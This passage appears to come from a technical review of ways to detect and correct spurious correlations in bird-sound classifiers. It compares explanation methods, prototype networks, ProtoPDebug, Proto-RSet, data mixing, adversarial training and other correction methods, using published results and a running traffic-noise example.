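A post-hoc explanation is most useful if it can reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this on hand and knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes, which is the image equivalent of a background swap.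 They counted the model as reliant if at least 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class, compared with under 10% for a normal model.

When the tag was in the picture, relevance maps usually marked it. For hand X-rays, maps for models that used the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is identical. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so someone who already suspected the tag could easily have wrongly concluded that a normal model used it. All the maps showed the blur poorly.

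Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown artefact by comparing maps from faulty and normal models on pictures without the artefact. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four mapping methods. This is weak similarity by their own guide, so the maps did differ. But someone with only one model couldn't make this comparison, and a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

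They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifiers.

| Explanation | Not warned about artefacts | Warned about artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

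Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. Concept scores measure how much a feature such as stripes affects a class, so somebody has to name the feature first. People who saw influential training pictures also gave normal classifiers a 3, so the pictures didn't help them tell normal classifiers from faulty ones.

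Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly disagree. They argue that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. Instead, they measured how accurately a separate classifier distinguished explanations from faulty and normal models. For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the separate classifier and 30 of each to test it.

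Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With relevance maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for pictures that had no artefact and belonged to unaffected classes, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps. Across the two sets, accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with concept scores.

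The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that people can't see. But I don't think the second solves the practical problem. Its separate classifier was trained on 140 models already labelled as faulty or normal for the artefact it had to detect. An ecologist who could train 70 bird classifiers with a traffic shortcut would already suspect traffic, and could test for it much more easily by swapping the background.

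Neither study used sound, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. A cough or a spoken announcement resembles the tag, while steady hiss is more like the blur. One advantage of audio is that a reviewer who examines clips of the roadside bird will hear the traffic if it is audible in nearly all of them, whereas the artefact was completely hidden in the hardest image test. The captioning method also worked without a list of suspects, although its models could only detect things they had a word for.

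### Comparison with prototypes

| Method | What it explains | Fidelity to the classifier in use | Need to know the suspect | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment masking | One decision | Runs the classifier itself, but on unnatural clips | No, if the sound is brief | Playing segments from many clips |
| Relevance maps | One decision, or an average over many | Use the classifier's own calculations, but methods can disagree | Often, in the image tests | Reading many spectrograms |
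| Listen to Interpret | One decision | Imitates the classifier, with 66% agreement in one test | No, if the dictionary includes the sound | Playing one filtered clip per decision |
| Captioned concepts | One class | Depends on masking and on accurate captions | No, if the models can name the sound | Reading a few phrases per class and checking them |
| AudioProtoPNet's prototypes | The whole model, species by species | Exact after the backbone, but only for its own classifier | No, if a person can recognise the sound | Playing about five clips per prototype |

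Captioning saves the most human time but needs far more computing. Checking 50 species, with 30 clips per species and 3,000 masked copies of each clip, would take 4.5 million runs of the classifier. Checking the same species in AudioProtoPNet takes the 1 hour 45 minutes of listening calculated earlier, but someone has to train that model first.

Sparse autoencoders may offer another way to examine a whole model without prototypes. They rewrite each embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) applied them to two speech models and found features for environmental noise, laughter and whispering. Adjusting features cut false speech detections in one of the models, Whisper, by 70%. But erasing a single concept required removing 19% to 27% of the features, so a reviewer couldn't expect to find just one "traffic"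 feature.

No published study appears to compare these methods with prototypes at finding spurious sounds. The closest comparison is in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023), which tests a version of Listen to Interpret that classifies sounds itself. This version recognised 70.1% of environmental sounds, compared with 63.6% for the prototype model APNet and 82.5% for a conventional network. The paper attributes much of the lead over APNet to a larger network, and accuracy doesn't show which method would find a spurious sound.

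Researchers could use the paired training sets from the captioning study to compare these methods directly. They could train AudioProtoPNet on the bird clips with wind, show some reviewers its prototypes and others the captions or relevance maps, and count how many in each group identify the wind. They would also need reviewers to examine the model trained without wind, to see how many report a shortcut that isn't there.

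## Correcting the model and checking the correction

Suppose that adding traffic to quiet clips raises the roadside bird's score more than adding wind does, so the classifier relies on traffic. Correcting it is one step in a cycle:

1. Inspect the model. A reviewer plays the clips closest to each of the species' prototypes and notes any with traffic and no bird.
2. Confirm the reliance with a test that changes the traffic and leaves the call alone.
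3. Find the cause in the data. Count how often traffic occurs with and without the species, and check who made the noisy recordings and where.
4. Correct the model, the data or the training.
5. Test again on recordings from new places, which played no part in training or in choosing the correction. If traffic still raises the score, or another sound has taken its place, go back to step 1.

The third step matters because similar noise prototypes can need different remedies. If one person made most of the recordings beside one road, the collection needs quieter recordings from elsewhere. If the label covers long stretches without a bird, as it did with the dipper and the stream, marking those stretches as background takes less work than collecting new recordings. If traffic is equally common with every species, the prototype may only set the general level of the scores, and there may be no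 shortcut to correct.

### Deleting a prototype

The quickest correction is to set the noise prototype's weight to zero and add the prototype's average contribution to the bias. This doesn't change the backbone or the other prototypes, so any call prototype that also responds to traffic will still do so.

Retraining can bring the fault back. If the prototypes are trained again on the same clips, traffic still predicts the label, so the loss still rewards a prototype that matches traffic. Even retraining only the last layer can undo a deletion. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* tested last-layer retraining on image classifiers, with a penalty on the weights of rejected prototypes. Those prototypes kept some of their weight, and their total weight grew with the number rejected. Fixing their weights at exactly zero and refitting the others avoids this problem, and it didn't lower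 accuracy in the same experiments.

### ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, present ProtoPDebug, which tries to stop a rejected prototype from returning. It works with ProtoPNet, the image model described earlier. For each prototype, software shows a person the training pictures that match it best. If the person rejects a match, the software cuts out the matching region, converts it to an embedding and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them. The person can also approve a match, which adds it to a list of valid patches. The model then trains further with two extra terms in its loss:

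L = L_ProtoPNet + λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_remember

L_forget is the highest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any of its forbidden patches, averaged over the classes. Minimising it pushes away whichever prototype is closest to a forbidden patch, throughout training. L_remember is the negative of the lowest similarity between a class's prototypes and its valid patches, also averaged over the classes. Minimising it pulls prototypes towards patches the person approved. The person then inspects the new prototypes, and the loop ends when they find none to reject.

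Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training photographs of three out of five bird species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned to rely on the squares and did badly on the test. With one example of each colour marked as forbidden, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. An earlier method, in which a person marks the relevant pixels of individual photographs, did worse even with every training photograph marked. But ProtoPDebug occasionally learned to use water in the background, which was not among the forbidden examples.

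The same thing happened with faults that nobody had planted, in five species for which ProtoPNet depended heavily on the background. In one case, the person rejected a prototype that showed tree branches, and the next version of the model had one that showed a chain. After two rounds of corrections, the person accepted every prototype. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, with gains for four of the five species. The share of the prototypes' strongest responses that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. A typical species would probably gain less, because these five were chosen for their dependence on the background.

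The third experiment used 250 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 7,390 of people without the disease. The feedback covered only obvious faults, such as prototypes that matched areas outside the body. After three rounds, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from two other collections, which still leaves many errors. This is the most relevant of the three results for bird recordings, because the test X-rays came from different sources than the training X-rays.

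ProtoPDebug may be weaker against a prototype that mixes two sounds. ProtoPNet's similarity falls steeply with distance, and the forgetting term uses the same formula. If the forbidden patch is pure traffic, (0, 1, 0), where the three numbers again stand for call, car and voice, then with the constant ε that Bontempelli and colleagues used, an exact copy of the patch has a similarity of 18.4, while a half-call, half-traffic prototype at (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a similarity of 1.1. The term therefore pushes much harder to remove the obvious noise prototype than to clean up the mixed one.

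### Proto-RSet

Training ProtoPDebug again after every round is slow. Proto-RSet, the method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead finds a large set of models that fit the training data almost equally well, then looks for one that doesn't use the rejected prototypes. All the models share the same backbone and prototypes, and differ only in the weights w of the last layer. If w* is the best set of weights, the training loss near it is approximately

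L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from w* in different directions. The software accepts every w whose loss is at most, say, 10% above the minimum. When a person rejects prototype j, the software keeps only the models with w(j) = 0. If two prototypes carry nearly the same information, the loss hardly changes when weight moves from one to the other, so the person can remove either one. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no acceptable model has w(j) = 0, the software reports that the prototype can't be removed.

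Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and each removal then took at most a few seconds. The researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model without lowering its accuracy.

The researchers also tested Proto-RSet with people recruited online. The model recognised 200 bird species, and its training pictures for 100 of them had coloured squares. Of its 1,509 prototypes, the researchers judged 27 to be clearly about the squares. The results cover 31 participants, who spent an average of 33.6 minutes on the task. The researchers excluded another 20 people who had found too few of the 27 or removed too many prototypes from pictures without squares, so the study gives little evidence of how reliably an untrained person finds and removes the right prototypes.

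| Method, given the same rejected prototypes | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. The researchers then looked for squares among the prototypes of the two models after correcting them with feedback from one participant, who had found all 27 prototypes. They found squares in 0.5% of Proto-RSet's prototypes and 6.3% of ProtoPDebug's. The counts, 7 and 21, are closer than the percentages because the ProtoPDebug model evidently used only about 330 prototypes. The participant had not marked the 7 that remained in Proto-RSet, and could have removed them too.

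The accuracy figures come from pictures without squares, so they should have improved if the model had stopped using the squares and learned to use the birds instead. Proto-RSet's accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising because it can only reweight prototypes the model already has. Counting prototypes also doesn't show whether adding a square to a new picture would still change the score.

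Proto-RSet's warnings need careful interpretation too. In a model that classifies skin lesions, the researchers cut the number of prototypes from 21 to 12, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software showed a warning against removing one more, which didn't seem to focus on the lesion. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning was useful here, but the software measures loss on the training data. If nearly every clip of the roadside bird contains traffic, a traffic prototype may be essential for fitting those clips, and a warning against removing it could mean that the shortcut is strong. Partly for this reason, the researchers allowed a 20% rise in loss in the user study.

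### Editing prototypes in audio models

All the results for ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet are on images. For audio, Zinemanas and colleagues provided a web application for editing APNet by hand. The APNet experiments described earlier removed only redundancy, so they don't show whether editing can remove a shortcut. AudioProtoPNet has no mechanism for removing or adding prototypes, and Heinrich and colleagues didn't introduce one in their later study of adversarial training.

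ProtoPDebug's forgetting term should be fairly easy to add to AudioProtoPNet, since it needs only a similarity between a prototype and a patch. Bontempelli and colleagues also froze the backbone, as AudioProtoPNet does in its second phase of training. Choosing which patches to forbid is harder. If the reviewer rejects a patch in which a car passes during a call, (1, 1, 0), a pure call prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it, so the forgetting term would push away that prototype too. Taking forbidden patches from clips without the bird would be safer.

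Proto-RSet would need more adaptation because it assumes that all class scores add up to 1, whereas AudioProtoPNet scores each species separately. Separate scoring might simplify the calculation, since each species has only five weights and a bias, but someone would have to work out the equivalent of H for AudioProtoPNet's loss.

### New recordings and mixed backgrounds

Changing the data addresses the reason the model learned the shortcut. The best remedy for the roadside bird is to record it away from roads and record other species beside them. This is harder for an individual bird that keeps to one territory. Stowell and colleagues could have waited for their chiffchaffs and tree pipits to change territory, but only 25% to 30% of them return each year.

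Recordists usually discard the stretches in which the bird is silent. Stowell and colleagues kept them and mixed every training clip with a background from each of the other birds. With 13 chiffchaffs, this made the training set 13 times as large, increasing it from 5,107 clips to about 66,000. Each bird's voice then occurs with every territory's background, which weakens the connection between the two.

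Their tests on chiffchaffs measured the effects of mixing and of a better sound representation separately. Mixing improved the ranking of the birds, though only just significantly (p = 0.048). It had a much clearer effect on how far the scores moved after a background swap. According to the coefficients of their statistical model, mixing cut this movement by about 58%, and the better representation cut it by about 40%. The tests on all three species used both changes together, so the improvements described earlier can't be credited to mixing alone. Even with mixing, the AUC for chiffchaffs recorded in a later year stayed at around 60%, probably in part because these birds change their songs.

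Stowell and colleagues also trained the classifier to recognise "background" as a class of its own, which made no significant difference to telling the birds apart. This is consistent with what happened with Merlin and the dipper. Merlin has to detect whether a dipper is singing at all, and the classifier with a background class did well at that kind of task, with an AUC above 95%.

Mixing with every other class works less well when there are many classes. In the invented roadside collection, traffic is 18 times as common with the roadside bird as without it (90% of clips against 5%). With only one other species, half of that species' clips receive a roadside background, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. With 100 species, only one copy in 100 receives a roadside background, and traffic remains more than eight times as common with the roadside bird. A developer with many species should therefore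 add the suspect background much more often than other backgrounds.

Mixing also can't remove traffic from the roadside bird's own clips. To make traffic equally common across species, the developer would have to add it to about 89% of the other species' clips, which would mask many of their calls. Even a few dozen traffic-free recordings of the roadside bird would help the model learn its call separately from the noise. If the developer retrains only the prototypes, the frozen backbone may still blend traffic into the embeddings of calls.

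### Adversarial training

AudioProtoPNet's standard training already adds random background noise. Adversarial training adds changes calculated to do as much damage as possible. For each training clip, software works out which tiny changes to the spectrogram x would most increase the error. The loss then has two parts:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) L(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the set of correct labels and δ is the calculated change. The first part penalises wrong scores, and the second penalises any difference between the scores for the altered and unaltered clips. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* compares changes calculated to produce wrong scores with changes calculated to disturb the embeddings. It also slightly perturbs the model's weights during training.

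The table gives cmAP on unaltered recordings. These models learned only the species in each test region, so the figures aren't comparable with those given earlier for AudioProtoPNet.

| AudioProtoPNet's training | Peru | Sapsucker Woods | Hawaii | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Changes that disturb the embeddings | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
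| Changes that produce wrong scores | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The prototypes also became more stable. The researchers altered test clips to make them resemble a randomly chosen prototype. They then calculated a score that is high if the model stays accurate and the embeddings move little towards that prototype. With changes as strong as those used in training, the score was 0.27 after ordinary training, 0.37 after training on disturbed embeddings and 0.65 after training on wrong scores. Training takes longer, but using the model needs no extra computation.

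A model can become more accurate and more stable while still relying on a shortcut. Adversarial training makes small, calculated changes to the input, and these disturb a loud rumble that fills the clip less than a faint call. If traffic predicts the label in the training data, the training might favour it as the more dependable cue. The gains on recordings from unattended recorders are encouraging, but they don't show which sounds the model stopped using. The researchers say tests with realistic noise are still necessary.

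### When there are few counterexamples

Correcting a model requires examples that break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, but a dataset with a strong shortcut has few of them. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on images with this shortage. Most of their training sets had 800 pictures, and in most groups the spurious feature and the label occurred together 98% of the time. Each of the rare groups had only 8 pictures that broke the pattern, and only 2 such pictures were available for choosing between versions of a corrected model.

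The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. The tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square regardless of its background's brightness, to recognise smiles regardless of a watermark, to detect cancer regardless of colour differences between hospitals, and to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles regardless of their size.

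| Method | What it does | Squares | Smiles | Cancer | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.1% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 52.1% | 57.5% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the most errors | 61.3% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the spurious feature's direction from the embeddings | 78.6% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
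| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 79.6% | 68.7% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | Generates pictures that change the model's answer, and adds those whose correct label hasn't changed | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

None of these methods needs prototypes, so they could also help people who use a conventional bird classifier. P-ClArC, for example, would estimate which direction in the embeddings corresponds to traffic and give every clip the same value along it. CFKD did best overall, but its "expert" was a second model trained on data without the correlation, and someone whose recordings contain the correlation wouldn't have such a model. CFKD would also need a generator that can make realistic altered recordings. On another version of the cancer data, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average, while the much simpler DFR raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%.

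DFR also did well on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group to retrain on instead of 8. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that collecting a hundred quiet clips of the roadside bird may help more than using a cleverer method.

With so few counterexamples, it is also hard to tell which correction worked. If a group has only two pictures, getting one wrong changes its accuracy by 50 percentage points. For the follicles, Delzer and Bender chose the version of P-ClArC that scored best on the pictures set aside for this purpose, and it reached 76.6% on the test. A version with one setting changed would have reached 81.1%.

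All the methods except CFKD also need labels showing which pictures contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by clustering relevance maps, but the results were often poor. In the smile data, only 6 of the 30 pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there. With labels obtained this way, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, which is worse than no correction. Audio may be easier to label, since a person can listen for traffic. To look for quiet clips, the person could rank all the clips by similarity to a noise prototype and listen to the least similar first.

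### How a correction can fail

A correction can hide a shortcut without removing it. Suppose the roadside bird has a pure call prototype, (1, 0, 0), and a pure traffic prototype with a weight of 1.5, so a passing car with no bird adds 1.5 to the logit. The developer deletes the traffic prototype and retrains the rest on the same recordings, and the call prototype moves to (4, 3, 0), with a weight of 2.5. As calculated earlier for this prototype, a passing car still adds 1.5, so the model relies on traffic as much as before. Inspecting the prototypes again would miss this because they all sound like calls, but testing the model on traffic without a bird would reveal it.

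A correction can also remove useful information. Delzer and Bender point out that P-ClArC changes the embeddings for all classes. However, a feature that misleads the model about one class may be valid evidence for another. In the earlier example of the marsh bird and the frog, suppressing the frog's call everywhere would stop the classifier from detecting frogs. ProtoPDebug can forbid the call for the marsh bird class only, but even then, someone who maps habitat may want the classifier to keep using it. Suppressing traffic noise could similarly make the classifier worse at detecting birds with low-pitched calls, such as bitterns, if the backbone represents the two sounds similarly.

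Finally, the score may improve only on the old test set. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected cancer model was right about 99.0% of the held-out pictures from its own collection and 55.3% of those in a balanced test, so the old score barely reflected the fault. A correction that works may even lower the old score, because the shortcut gives right answers on that test set. In the squares task, Group DRO got about half of the rare pictures right, up from almost none, but lost some accuracy on the common ones. On a test set made up almost entirely of common pictures, overall accuracy would have fallen.

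For the roadside bird, the final test should therefore use recordings from new places and report results separately for clips with the bird and traffic, the bird alone, traffic alone and neither. It should also repeat the comparison of traffic with wind, and include voices and running water in case the model has replaced one shortcut with another. If the developer uses the results to choose the next correction, the next test needs recordings from somewhere else, because these places are no longer new.
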